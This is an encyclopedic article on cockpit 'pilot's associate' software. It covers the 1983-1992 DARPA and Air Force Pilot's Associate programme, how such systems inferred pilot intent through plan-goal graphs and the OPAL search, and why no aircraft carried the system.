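# Pilot's associate systems: cockpit computers that infer what the pilot is trying to do

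## Why a cockpit computer would need to know the pilot's goals

A pilot's associate is cockpit software that observes what the crew does, infers what they are trying to achieve, and adapts its help accordingly. It may rearrange the displays, propose a new route or tactic, or take over a task. The name comes from the Pilot's Associate, a research programme for single-seat fighters that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. Engineers then applied the idea to helicopters, European cockpits and eventually fields outside aviation. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) counted more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries and conservatively estimated their total cost at 240 million US dollars.

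Suppose a pilot raises the landing gear on approach to a runway, when it would normally come down and stay down. He may be abandoning the landing to climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around. The wheels may have failed to lock, and he is retracting them so that he can lower them again. Or he may have concluded that the gear will never lock and decided to land on the aircraft's belly. The action is the same in each case, but the pilot needs different help. For a go-around, he needs climb information and a route back to the start of the approach. To retry the gear, he needs to see its position and the hydraulic pressure. If he has decided to land without the wheels, a loud warning that they are up is worse than useless. The example comes from Rouse and Hammer's *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a NASA contractor report that used the Pilot's Associate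 as its test case.

### What an associate adds to an autopilot

Aircraft already carry a lot of automation that works without information about the pilot's goals. A flight-control law, for example, is a set of equations that turns the pilot's stick and pedal movements, and measurements of the aircraft's motion, into commands to the control surfaces. If the pilot pulls back on the stick, the nose comes up, and the equations are the same whether the pilot is avoiding a hill or performing aerobatics.

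An autopilot has a goal only in the limited sense that it keeps correcting the difference between the altitude or heading the pilot dials in and the measured value. Rouse and Hammer describe automated functions in general as controllers. A decision either switches a controller on or changes its setpoint, the value it is to reach. They warn that a controller given a bad setpoint "will inexorably pursue this goal", even if this leads to oscillation or instability. The autopilot contains no information about whether the pilot still has a reason to be at the chosen altitude.

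Automation can be sophisticated without taking the pilot's goals into account. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, Miller and Boeing's Matthew Hannen (1999) classed even the advanced sensors and targeting systems of an experimental Army helicopter as traditional automation, because each served a single function "without explicit reference to operator goals".

An associate system is a set of aiding programs that together cover most of an expert crew member's work, take some initiative and otherwise follow the pilot's lead. According to Miller and Dorneich, the people who chose the word "associate" deliberately preferred it to "drone", "assistant" and "coach". They meant a machine competent enough to start things on its own, or even to interrupt, but always in service of the pilot's goals and, wherever feasible, with his authorisation.

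A cockpit computer would need to know the pilot's goals because it covers so many subjects. Designers of a program that only suggests fuel-saving altitudes can assume that its user wants to save fuel. But a program that covers navigation, threats, engines and weapons has to put one of them on the screen first, and which one depends on what the pilot is trying to do. Rouse and Hammer give an example. Radar sometimes shows two aircraft flying close together as one blip, and the knowledge engineers, whose job was to turn pilots' expertise into rules, wanted to know when the display should report that the blip had split. A pilot who is asked at what range he wants to be told will name one, but his answer is likely to be poor, because the right moment depends on whether he is attacking those aircraft or they are attacking him.

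### Actions, plans, goals and intent

An *action* is a single thing the pilot does, such as moving the gear lever. An action the aircraft can sense is also a *control input*, which covers use of the stick, throttle and switches, display selections, and spoken commands. A *goal* is a state of affairs the pilot wants, such as being safely on the ground. A *plan* is a way of reaching a goal, made up of smaller goals or actions. A normal landing and a belly landing are two plans for the same goal, but only the belly landing includes raising the gear. The Pilot's Associate stored the links between goals, plans and actions in a network called a plan-goal graph.

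A plan in this sense need not fix the order of its steps. Norman Geddes, one of the first engineers to work on inferring pilots' intentions by computer, distinguished plans from scripts, which are procedures with a set sequence. This matters in practice because a program designed to match scripts will treat a harmless change of order as significant.

*Intent* means the pilot's current goals and the plans he has adopted to reach them. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as its working definition. In his account, intentions are relatively stable attitudes that a person uses in further reasoning. They concern the future, narrow down which actions are worth considering, and provide partial plans that the person fills in later.

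Because a pilot's plans are stable, intent inference (working out the pilot's current goals and plans from control inputs and the situation) has a chance of being useful. A decision to land made two minutes ago is still a good guide to what the pilot will do in the next two minutes. But plans are also partial, which limits what software can infer. A pilot may have decided to land but not yet how, in which case there is no complete plan to infer.

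The computer would also need to know how the pilot wants to achieve his goal. Schneider gives the example of an aircraft that has to keep a target under observation. Against an adversary who could detect the aircraft, the operator might fly fast for manoeuvrability and stay far enough away to survive, while still getting the detail he needs in one pass. Against a less capable adversary, he might fly slowly to save fuel and stay longer. The goal is the same in both cases, so a system could infer it perfectly and still propose a method the pilot would never accept.

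### Three sources of intent

Not all intent needs inferring. McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, described the work of a McDonnell Aircraft and Texas Instruments team on the cockpit interface of the Pilot's Associate in the late 1980s, and they listed three sources from which software could learn what the pilot wants:

- **A direct command.** The pilot presses a switch or selects a display, and the request is complete as it stands.
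- **A command that the machine must expand.** Their example is "fence check", the routine by which a fighter pilot sets up the aircraft for combat before entering hostile airspace. The pilot specifies that it should happen, and the software supplies the steps.
- **Inference from behaviour in context.** The pilot has asked for nothing, and the software interprets what he does, or fails to do, in the light of the situation.

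A direct command can fail because a switch sticks or a speech recogniser mishears. With "fence check", the purpose is beyond doubt, and any error is in the steps. Only inference can get the purpose itself wrong, by concluding that the pilot has a goal he does not have, which engineers call a false positive.

One hand movement can belong to two of these categories at once. Moving the gear lever directly commands the landing gear, and it also gives an associate evidence about what else the pilot may want. McCoy and Boys give the example of a pilot who opens the "Systems" menu. From the order of button presses alone, which they liken to syntax, a program can infer that he wants some systems page. If the engine has been showing signs of trouble that he would have noticed, the program can infer that he wants the detailed engine display. They liken this second kind of knowledge to semantics. The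 second inference is far more useful, but it depends on a guess about what the pilot has noticed.

### Recognising a plan from the outside

Artificial intelligence researchers call this problem plan recognition, which means explaining observed actions by the plan they belong to. Much of the early work concerned language, where a program had to recognize the purpose behind a question to answer it well. Plan recognition is a form of what logicians call abduction, or reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, by Goldman, Geib and Miller, describes its probabilistic model in those terms.

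People learn very young to infer what others are trying to do. Schneider cites research in which children between 9 and 15 months old recognised an adult's goal even when the attempt failed. Failed attempts matter in a cockpit too, since a pilot whose landing gear did not lock was still trying to make a normal landing.

The difficulty of inferring a person's goals depends on whether he is trying to convey them, hide them, or neither. In *intended* recognition, he speaks or acts in order to be understood, choosing informative words and correcting misunderstandings. In *keyhole* recognition, the observer watches someone who is making no such effort, as if through a keyhole. A pilot who says "fence check" is trying to be understood. A pilot who raises the gear usually just wants the wheels up and isn't thinking about what the software will conclude. Schneider's survey also includes software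 that looks for network intruders who actively hide their purposes, but cockpit systems have generally been able to assume a cooperative pilot.

They also assume that the pilot acts for reasons. McCoy and Boys say that the software must treat behaviour as purposive "unless erroneous", but the program can't classify an action as an error unless it already has an estimate of what the pilot was trying to do. When his behaviour doesn't match what the software predicted, McCoy and Boys allow it to revise its estimate of his intent, supply a step he left out, alert him to a wrong step, or conclude that he has lost track of the situation. The first response assumes that the software was wrong and the others assume that the pilot was, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which assumption is right.

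The computer can also misread the pilot by assuming that he shares its beliefs. *A Model Of Plan Inference*, a paper about conversation rather than flying, argues that plan inference often fails when the observer makes this assumption about the actor. In an aircraft, this could happen when the landing gear has locked but its indicator light is dead. The pilot raises the gear to try again, which is sensible given what he can see. A program that reads a working lock sensor, and assumes the pilot also knows the gear is locked, will find no reason for a retry and may infer that he is starting a go-around.

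### Describing what the pilot does, and prescribing what he should do

Software that plans and software that interprets use much of the same knowledge, so it is easy to write a planning rule where an interpretation rule is needed, or the reverse. Rouse and Hammer give the example of a low-thrust landing, in which the pilot of an aircraft short of engine power flies the approach faster than usual and lowers the gear late. They say it would be wrong to detect this landing with a rule that looks for engine faults, even though such a rule seems appropriate because an aircraft with an associate would already have engine diagnoses available.

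An engine fault is a reason to fly a low-thrust landing, but whether the pilot is flying one depends on how much thrust he is using. Software that infers his plan from the fault would miss a pilot who limits thrust for practice with working engines. It would make a worse mistake with a pilot who has a failing engine but continues a normal approach. He may not have noticed the failure, which is when a warning would help most, but the software would report that he is already doing the right thing.

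Human-factors engineers use performance models that run forwards, from a situation to the demands it makes, then to a plan, a procedure and finally behaviour. McCoy and Boys proposed running such a model backwards, from a pilot's observed behaviour to the situation that must have prompted it. This works to the extent that the model describes what pilots actually do. If it describes what the manual says they should do, the backward version will work only when pilots follow the manual.

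### What the aircraft can observe

The observable behaviour that McCoy and Boys list consists of the pilot's stick and throttle movements, his voice commands, and his use of the touch panel, the cockpit switches (including those on the stick and throttle) and the helmet sight for designating targets. They also expected a separate monitor of his physical state, meant to detect overload or a blackout under high acceleration, to supply his eye movements and direction of gaze. Physiological sensing was mostly planned rather than implemented. Miller and Dorneich report that the two big American programmes inferred intent chiefly by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's functions, partly because the sensors of the time weren't good enough.

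McCoy and Boys acknowledged that the same behaviour can serve different purposes. To narrow the possibilities, they relied on the current segment of the mission, other tasks in progress or just finished, and nearby threats. Cooper, Horvitz and Curry (1988) built a prototype for NASA, described in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, that assigned probabilities to three competing goals based on the phase of flight and updated them as new observations came in.

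Context does not remove the ambiguity, partly because pilots have several goals at once. McCoy and Boys distinguish standing goals, such as keeping to a safe flight path, from those that a particular situation creates, and a single turn of the aircraft can serve both. The computers also cannot directly detect some of what explains an action, such as what the pilot saw through the canopy or what he has decided to do but not yet begun.

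### Why single-seat fighters made the problem pressing

The interface in earlier fighters did not need information about the pilot's plans. McCoy and Boys describe it as receiving his switch and stick inputs, responding to them, and occasionally giving a simple cue. Then the information in the cockpit grew faster than pilots' ability to take it in. *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted Ronald Yates, who managed the Air Force's F-16 programme, as saying of the pilot, "Often, he doesn't know what to do first." Yates wanted something to point out the threat that was about to kill the pilot, rather than more sensors or switches.

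In some military jets, a second crew member could work out what the pilot needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Idea of Pilotless Combat Planes Is Taking Off* described one, Air Force navigator Gary Presuhn, who gave the pilot crucial assistance from the second seat. Researchers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base hoped computers would one day do all or most of his work. Without being told, a good back-seater hears the pilot's voice tighten, feels the aircraft turn and knows which page to call up. A single-seat fighter has nobody to do that, and the Pilot's Associate was meant to fill roughly that gap. Rouse and Hummel's *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) described its purpose as improving the pilot's situational awareness, his grasp of what is happening around him, by helping him manage information and control the aircraft.

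A computer that infers the pilot's goals saves him the time it would take to explain them. McCoy and Boys compare fighters, where inference is useful because the workload is high and the pilot has very few seconds, with crewed space platforms, where it is useful because a few people must run many subsystems. In a fighter, every explanation the pilot has to give uses up some of the attention that the computer's help was supposed to save. A wrong guess also uses up attention, because he has to notice it, work out what the computer assumed, and undo it. Whether inferring is better than asking therefore depends on how often the computer guesses wrong and how easily the pilot can correct it.

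## The Pilot's Associate programme, 1983 to 1992: origins, architecture and replanning

### An Illinois forerunner

About ten years before the Pilot's Associate began, the Air Force was paying for a cockpit computer that would follow the pilot's intentions. In *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations*, Chien, Davis and colleagues (1975) described a prototype that they had built at the University of Illinois and demonstrated that February. The prototype dealt with equipment failures. The engineers simulated a single-seat fighter with two engines, two fuel tanks, and enough valves and pumps for either tank to feed either engine. A human observer could instruct a program called Gremlin to jam a valve, stop an engine or set one on fire.

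The decision program had to detect the failure, choose a correction and check whether the correction was working. If several things failed at once, it handled the most critical first. It also had to avoid working against the pilot, who might be trying to fix the same fault, so the Illinois team wanted it to be "capable of recognizing pilot actions and intentions". They gave it a helper program, the Pilot Model, that monitored the pilot's movements of the stick and thrust levers. For example, if an engine catches fire and the pilot pulls back its lever to cut its fuel, the fuel flow drops. A program that monitored only the fuel flow could mistake the drop for another fault and try to restore the flow.

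The simulation was simple, though. The aircraft stayed below 10,000 feet, could not yaw, and had no enemies. For the next phase, the team planned to add navigation and to handle imprecise and conflicting data with logical rather than probabilistic reasoning. Sixteen years later, engineers on the Pilot's Associate still listed reasoning under uncertainty among the capabilities they lacked.

### How the programme came about

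In October 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, a roughly ten-year effort to produce machine intelligence by developing chips, computers and software together. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to develop the technology first and let the uses follow. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the Good Science Project's history of the programme's applications, says Kahn thought it rather pointless to name those uses in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought he could not win support for the programme in Washington without naming them. The published plan therefore promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, a battle-management system for the Navy, and the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force.

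Cooper also wanted the applications to create demand for the research. According to Rouse and Hummel, the Pilot's Associate would test and help to direct technologies such as speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computing. The programme's planners therefore chose tasks they knew were beyond the computers and software of the day, and counted on other DARPA projects to supply what was missing.

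The 1983 plan described the Pilot's Associate only vaguely. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, the agency hired Perceptronics and other companies to work out what such a system might be. These studies settled on five cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Scientists at the Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratories in Dayton, Ohio, then did most of the planning. In 1985 and 1986 they wrote a statement of work that one of them remembered as "an almost philosophical document". It set no detailed requirements for performance, including how fast or reliable the finished system had to be. He thought the freedom to discover objectives along the way was worth the risk.

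The Air Force was an enthusiastic customer. It convened one board of leading AI researchers and another of experienced flight crews and engineers. Lieutenant General Robert Kelly, the vice commander of Tactical Air Command, backed the work. DARPA gave relatively little direction in the early years.

### Contractors, money and phases

DARPA and the Air Force selected two teams in February 1986. Lockheed-Georgia led eight companies and universities, received 13.2 million dollars and worked on air-to-air combat. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies, received 8.8 million and worked on attacking ground targets. Roland and Shiman report that both companies also contributed half the cost, because they expected the work to help them win the far larger contract for the Advanced Tactical Fighter. The two awards totalled 22 million dollars. Miller reports that the Army later committed 80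 million to the programme's helicopter successor.

In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality*, a post on a company blog, Lockheed's technical lead, David S. (2013), recalls the team's first meeting, which was full of specialists in expert systems and user interfaces. When somebody asked who would integrate their work, nobody spoke. He suggested that Lockheed should, since it was the prime contractor, and he got the job.

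John Retelle, DARPA's first manager for the programme, and Michael Kaul of the BDM Corporation laid out the schedule at a workshop in October 1985. Their talk appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986). In the first phase, through 1988, the contractors would build the expert systems, link them and test them in the laboratory. In the second, in 1989 and 1990, they would move to full-mission simulators that could give the pilot enough work for the help to make a visible difference. They would also transfer their software to a parallel computer (one with many processors working at once), which they could choose from those Strategic Computing was developing. The last planned demonstration was a complete mission in real time.

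### The modules

Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, divide the system into two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface. The assessors determine conditions inside and outside the aircraft, and the planners plan how to respond. Captain Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Major Carl Lizza was its programme manager.

The situation assessor covered the world outside the aircraft. In the 1985 design, another program first merged the reports from the radar and other outward-looking sensors, and the assessor combined the result with what intelligence officers already knew about enemy positions. Retelle wanted it to tell the pilot who was out there, what they seemed to intend, and which of them was likely to kill him first. The last two required prediction, because radar gives an aircraft's position and speed, but the threat it poses depends on what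 its pilot does next. The assessor therefore also had to infer intent, in this case that of enemy pilots who had good reason to hide it.

System status did the same for the aircraft itself. A pilot can look up an engine limit in the manual, but Retelle pointed out that it is much harder to spot a trend and predict its effect on the mission an hour later. The module was therefore meant to compare sensor readings with a model of how the equipment should behave and diagnose faults before they became emergencies. Retelle also hoped it would help in emergencies that no manual covers, and mentioned the DC-10 crash in Chicago, where the right information in time might have allowed the pilot to do something.

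The mission planner maintained the plan that the pilot had prepared before take-off. A route through defended airspace has to allow for fuel, timing, other aircraft in the attack and the procedures friendly forces use to identify each other, and changing one of these can disrupt the others. The tactics planner worked on a much shorter timescale, dealing with decisions such as whether to attack or evade, which of two incoming missiles to avoid first, and when to start the manoeuvre. There might be no time to discuss these decisions, and Retelle expected the aircraft to carry out some of the responses partly or fully automatically.

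The pilot-vehicle interface connected all this to the pilot. It received his commands, selected what to display, and contained the software that inferred his goals. Engineers also hoped he could speak to it, but cockpits are noisy, and the Good Science Project puts the planned vocabulary at about fifty short commands. The Navy's battle-management software, which ran in quieter rooms, had a vocabulary of several thousand words.

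### Who coordinates the experts?

None of these five modules has coordination as its stated job. Retelle treated it as an open research problem in 1985. He imagined a pilot with an engine fire, several unidentified radars illuminating him, an order from a command aircraft to go somewhere else, and two missiles locked onto him. Each expert system would have an urgent message for the pilot, and all the messages might be correct. Retelle asked, "Who gets to the pilot first?" He also did not know whether the expert systems should share one database or keep their own.

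One solution was a separate executive program. *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes a Boeing project for the same two sponsors. Boeing built four prototypes: an "integration controller", a situation assessor, a mission planner, and a fourth that received information from the other three and managed what appeared in the cockpit. Boeing ran the prototypes on their own and then connected them to an engineering flight simulator.

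Lockheed's early design used a blackboard, a shared store where each program posts its findings and looks for others it can use. If the system status program posts a fuel leak, the mission planner can pick it up without a special connection between the two programs. Roland and Shiman describe this design as loosely coupled. Loose coupling makes it easy to add or change a program, which suits a research project, but the programs spend time posting and searching.

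A blackboard lets programs share information, but it does not resolve conflicts between them. The Good Science Project relates that when Lockheed combined its expert systems, each followed its own objective and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, a mission planner designed to save fuel would recommend the direct route, while a tactics planner designed to keep the aircraft alive would recommend turning away. Adding rules to either planner would not help, because each recommendation is correct for its own objective. Lockheed's solution was the plan-goal graph. If the software can use the graph to infer the pilot's goals, it can favour the advice that serves them. Intent inference was therefore useful both for choosing displays and for part of an executive's work, resolving conflicts between planners.

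### Replanning around a new threat

Retelle's example of replanning is a fighter pilot flying at 200 feet at night who has planned a route through a valley. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, tells him to avoid the valley and take another route. He cannot work out a new mission on the pad strapped to his knee while concentrating on staying clear of the ground.

Suppose the reason is a missile battery that nobody knew about at the briefing, and the fighter's own sensors have just detected its radar. The module duties described by Retelle and by Banks and Lizza imply roughly this sequence. The figures are illustrative.

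The situation assessor identifies the radar, estimates its position, and compares the missile's reach with the route ahead. If a mountain shields the route from the battery, the battery should appear on the map, but the plan doesn't need to change. If the route passes through the missile's reach, both planners start replanning.

The tactics planner deals with the next minute or so. It has to establish whether the radar is searching or already tracking the fighter, since only tracking calls for an immediate manoeuvre. If the battery has fired, the planner chooses a turn and when to release decoys. If not, it may only need to keep a ridge between the aircraft and the radar until there is a new route.

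Meanwhile the mission planner searches for other routes to the target. Say the best detour adds 40 nautical miles. At 480 knots the fighter covers eight miles a minute, so it will arrive five minutes late. That could be harmless, or it could put the pilot over the target after the aircraft assigned to protect him have left. He could fly faster, but that would burn more fuel, and the planner needs the remaining fuel figure from system status to calculate whether he could still get home. If the planner finds no route that meets every requirement, it has to relax one by accepting a late arrival, a smaller fuel reserve or a few seconds within the missile's range.

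Retelle and Kaul told the workshop that expert systems were good at relaxing constraints. But the program needs a way to decide which constraint matters least, which depends on the pilot's goal. For example, arriving late may defeat the purpose of the flight if he is escorting other aircraft, but it may hardly matter if he is taking photographs.

The proposal then goes to the interface, which has to decide when to show it as well as how. A pilot who is dodging a missile doesn't need a revised arrival time, so the interface should hold the new route until he has finished. It should then show him what he would give up by taking that route, the five minutes or the fuel, so that he doesn't have to work it out himself before agreeing.

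If he accepts, every module works from the new route. The mission planner stops treating his departure from the old route as an error, the situation assessor looks for threats along the new one, the fuel forecast uses the longer distance, and the displays change to match. These changes help if he has really accepted, but a mistaken acceptance makes all of them wrong. A pilot may also press nothing and turn towards the new route, in which case the software has to infer whether he has adopted the plan or is just avoiding a hill. If it guesses wrong, every module works from a route he does not intend to fly. If he rejects the proposal, the battery still lies across the old route, and the designers need a rule to stop the same suggestion from coming back every few seconds.

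### What the demonstrations achieved

Lockheed showed a working system in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. It identified a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The assessors, planners and interface therefore all worked together on one mission. Lizza, whom Roland and Shiman quote, called the demonstration "the pinnacle of the program". McDonnell performed poorly at the same milestone, according to Roland and Shiman.

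None of this ran in real time. The Good Science Project reports that the computers needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, a route that should take ten seconds to compute would take a minute, and the fighter in the valley, flying at 480 knots, would cover eight nautical miles before its pilot saw the detour. Nobody considered this a failure at the time, because the team had not used the fastest machines available and the planners expected parallel computers to close the gap by about 1990.

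Lockheed held another demonstration in November 1989. By then the engineers had rewritten some of the software in faster programming languages, moved some of the expert systems to newer machines, and improved the system's reasoning with imperfect sensor data. Accounts differ on how much these changes achieved. DARPA's *Technology Transition* (1997) says the 1989 demonstrations produced a system that would run in real time, for a generic advanced fighter. The Good Science Project says the system still had to be made ready for the pace and uncertainty of battle after that date. Roland and Shiman write that the engineers found real-time performance so difficult that they changed the whole design for it. The accounts may be compatible if the 1989 system kept up with a simplified laboratory mission. However, DARPA gives no timings, and the only measurement in the three accounts is the sixfold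 shortfall of 1988.

### The lessons Banks and Lizza drew

Banks and Lizza published their assessment in June 1991, with a year of the programme still to run. In a passage from their conclusion, reprinted by the Good Science Project, they wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They presented this as partly intended, since DARPA had wanted a project that would advance research, and then listed the technology that was missing.

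They listed methods for reasoning under uncertainty first. A rule such as "if the aircraft is hostile and closing, warn the pilot" depends on whether the aircraft is hostile, but sensors often support only a guess. If the situation assessor passes that guess on as fact, the tactics planner builds on it, and the pilot sees firm advice based on weak evidence.

They also lacked techniques for modelling the pilot. The programme could collect rules about tactics by interviewing fighter pilots, but it had much less basis for modelling what a pilot has noticed, what he is trying to do or how much more he can take in. The interface and the choice between conflicting advice both depended on such models. The third need was better development tools. They counted all three among the areas where there had been too little research to build the Pilot's Associate as its planners had imagined it.

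Verification was a separate problem that faster computers would not have solved, and Banks and Lizza said it was fast becoming an issue for the programme. Before an aircraft carries software that advises on weapons and evasion, somebody has to show that it will not give dangerous advice. Testing every case is impractical for a large set of rules. Thirty true-or-false conditions already allow more than a billion combinations, and a fighter's expert systems would use far more than thirty. Engineers had established ways of testing flight-control equations, but Banks and Lizza found that the techniques for testing knowledge-based systems were lacking.

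### The change of direction after 1988

According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA ordered the Air Force shortly after the success of March 1988 to turn the Pilot's Associate into a short-term, low-risk development that used available computers. They link the order to politics in Washington. The Packard Commission, a presidential commission on defence management, had recommended in 1986 that DARPA build more prototypes that the services could use, and Congress wanted results from Strategic Computing. The programme moved to DARPA's office for prototypes and to a different kind of funding. Lizza recalled that his team no longer had the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail".

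The Good Science Project instead says that the Air Force itself chose the new course, because the demonstration had pleased it so much that it hoped to have a system flying missions within three years. Roland and Shiman's account is more reliable here because it draws on the recollections of Lizza, who was on the Air Force's side of the project and remembered the order as a shock. It is still quite possible that senior Air Force officers welcomed a decision that dismayed their own scientists.

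The original design had depended on moving the software to experimental parallel machines in the second phase and on having room to invent the methods that Banks and Lizza found missing. Under the order, the contractors had to use existing machines and deliver a usable product, which left little room for invention. Lockheed and the Air Force replaced the blackboard with a tightly coupled design in which the modules shared memory. This can run faster because the modules reach each other's data directly, but it is harder to change one module without disturbing the others.

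The final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success". David S. remembers that Air Force pilots praised it, but Lizza said that the behaviour of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". Neither man is a neutral witness. David S. was writing a fond memoir of his employer some twenty years later, and Lizza had watched DARPA cut short the research he believed in. But Lizza was criticising his own programme, and his complaint was specifically about the displays, where the pilot would have seen whether the system understood him.

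### Why no aircraft carried it

DARPA did not regard the programme as a failure. In a 1997 account, it said that the Pilot's Associate was intended for aircraft after 2000, that F-15 pilots took part in a further series of tests in 1992, and that elements of the technology were then going into the Air Force's F-22 fighter and the Army's helicopter programme. On this view, there was never a complete system ready to install, and parts of the technology were reaching aircraft by the normal route. However, the account comes from a collection of the agency's success stories and does not name the elements that went into the F-22. The link to the Army's programme is easier to confirm, because Miller describes that programme as extending and implementing this work.

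Roland and Shiman blame the change of direction, which in their view "undermined any possibility" of a worthwhile working system. They add that no pilot's associate had entered operational use by the end of the 1990s. The Good Science Project instead emphasises technical problems. It reports that by about 1991 the software still could not reliably perform essential functions such as recognising some manoeuvres and predicting the positions that would result. This was a serious gap, because in air combat a tactics planner that misjudges where the opponent will be in ten seconds will recommend the wrong turn. The Good Science Project still credits the programme with doing what Cooper wanted, by showing researchers what a real application would require.

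The technical explanation is stronger. There was already no sound way to reason about uncertain data or to verify a large set of rules before 1988, so DARPA's order did not cause either problem, and a more patient sponsor would still have had to wait for solutions. The order ended the search early and committed the contractors to a product while both problems were unsolved. The Air Force had no clear way to decide that the system was ready to fly, because the programme had no performance requirement from the start and no accepted method of verification at the end.

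## How the Pilot's Associate inferred goals from actions, 1986 to 1991

Lockheed's Pilot's Associate used a program called OPAL (Operator Plan Analysis Logic) to infer the pilot's goals. According to *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999), a NASA report on a similar, later program, OPAL came out of Norman Geddes's research and was first tried on a small process-control system rather than an aircraft. In the cockpit, the interface used OPAL's output to choose displays, predict what information and equipment the pilot would need, and classify the pilot's errors. The tactics planner also received this output.

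OPAL searched the plan-goal graph, which Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990), in *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, called the key to the system's architecture.

### A network of possible explanations

Goals are at the top of the graph. Each goal is linked to the plans that could achieve it, each plan to the smaller goals it requires, and so on down to single actions such as moving a lever. The links below a goal show ways to achieve it, and the links above an action show possible reasons the pilot took it.

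The entries include details as well as names. For example, the normal-landing plan has a slot for the destination airport, and a request for the range to an enemy aircraft has a slot for how precisely the pilot needs to know it.

Rouse and Hammer describe three kinds of link. An *interpretation link* joins an action to a plan that could explain it, or a plan to a goal that it could serve. Each interpretation link has an if-then rule with conditions on the state of the aircraft and its surroundings. An *exclusion link* joins two plans or goals that make no sense together, such as a normal landing and a low-thrust landing. An *information-need link* joins a plan to whatever the pilot has to see to carry it out. For a normal landing, that could include a map of the airport and its radio and navigation frequencies.

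Callantine and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conditions on the interpretation links. Feasibility constraints give the range of conditions in which a plan can work. Ambiguity constraints apply when one plan could serve several goals, and they follow normal practice by selecting the goal a pilot would properly pursue with that plan, given the aircraft's present state. This default is sensible, but it makes software that is meant to be descriptive slightly prescriptive, and it will favour the wrong goal when a pilot has a good reason to depart from normal practice.

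Academic work on plan recognition used a device much like the exclusion link. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general theory in which some types of action could not overlap. Their example, reproduced in *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026), is that one act of cooking cannot make both fettuccine Alfredo and fettuccine marinara. Goldman and colleagues describe Kautz and Allen's version of the problem as roughly graph covering, which means finding plans that together account for the observed actions. OPAL instead took each action as it came and tried to fit it into an interpretation it already had.

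### How the search ran

Callantine and colleagues give the order in which OPAL looked for explanations, and Rouse and Hammer describe the climb through the graph. Put together, the procedure goes like this:

1. At the start of the flight, OPAL marks as active the goals and plans that belong to the mission as a whole.
2. When the pilot acts, OPAL checks the active scripts, the step-by-step procedures he is already working through. If the action belongs to one of them, the search is over.
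3. If no script accounts for the action, OPAL checks whether it supports a plan that is already active.
4. If it doesn't, the search climbs. OPAL tries the rule on each link leading up from the action. Where the conditions hold, it arrives at a plan that could be active. From there it climbs to a goal, then to a larger plan, then to a larger goal, and it stops as soon as it reaches something already active.
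5. The plans and goals along that path become active, and the exclusion links remove any that cannot coexist with them.
6. If the climb finds no path, OPAL marks the action as a possible error.

The stopping rule saves work. If OPAL has already inferred that the pilot is trying to land, it doesn't need to work out again why he wants to be on the ground. The rule also keeps the interpretation stable, because OPAL tries explanations that fit its current interpretation before it looks for new ones. But an early mistake can cause OPAL to misinterpret later actions. Once it has wrongly marked a plan as active, it will match any action that could belong to that plan at step 3 and stop before considering the alternatives.

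The active plans then determine what goes on the screens. The interface gathers the information needed for all of them and adds displays until it has shown everything or run out of space. When space is short, information for a wrongly inferred plan can displace information for the pilot's actual plan.

The interface also had small programs called message experts, which controlled some of what reached the screen without using the pilot's inferred plans. Each one detected one kind of event, such as a compressor stall, or controlled one feature of a display, such as the range of a map. They were rarely longer than fifty lines and looked like tables, so an engineer could see what each one did. Checking a display chosen from the pilot's plans was harder, because the fault might lie in the inference that made a plan active or in the link from that plan to the information.

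### Raising the landing gear

Rouse and Hammer worked through the method on a sample graph for the landing gear. It contains the go-around, the belly landing (their "gear-up landing") and the retry (their "gear-cycle plan"), and also the usual reason for raising the gear, a climb after take-off.

The software in the example can read the position of the gear lever, the position of the wheels and the lock indicator. A single hydraulic system moves the gear, and sensors report the system's pressure, fluid level and pump state. If the hydraulics fail, a bottle of compressed air can blow the gear down. The software can also read the state of the engines and fuel, and the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Rouse and Hammer define each plan but give only some of the conditions in the rules, so parts of the following cases are illustrative.

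If the pilot raises the gear just after the fighter leaves the ground, the rule for a climb holds, because a climb normally follows take-off. The rules for the other three plans fail because those plans require an approach to land. OPAL marks the climb as active and stops searching when it reaches the mission plan that includes the climb.

The same fighter is now three miles from a runway, with the normal-landing plan active. The pilot has lowered the gear and raises it again. If one wheel shows as unlocked and the aircraft is still descending steadily, the rule for the gear-cycle plan applies. Retrying the gear serves the already active landing plan, so the system climbs only a very short way through the graph and doesn't have to drop any plan. The interface keeps the airport map and frequencies up and adds the gear position and hydraulic pressure.

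If all three wheels are locked, and the pilot has pushed the throttles forward and begun to climb, the go-around rule applies instead. A pilot can't do a go-around and a normal landing at the same time, so the system removes the normal landing from the active set, along with its requests for screen space. The search continues up to the goal of being safely on the ground, which is still active because the pilot intends to circle and try again.

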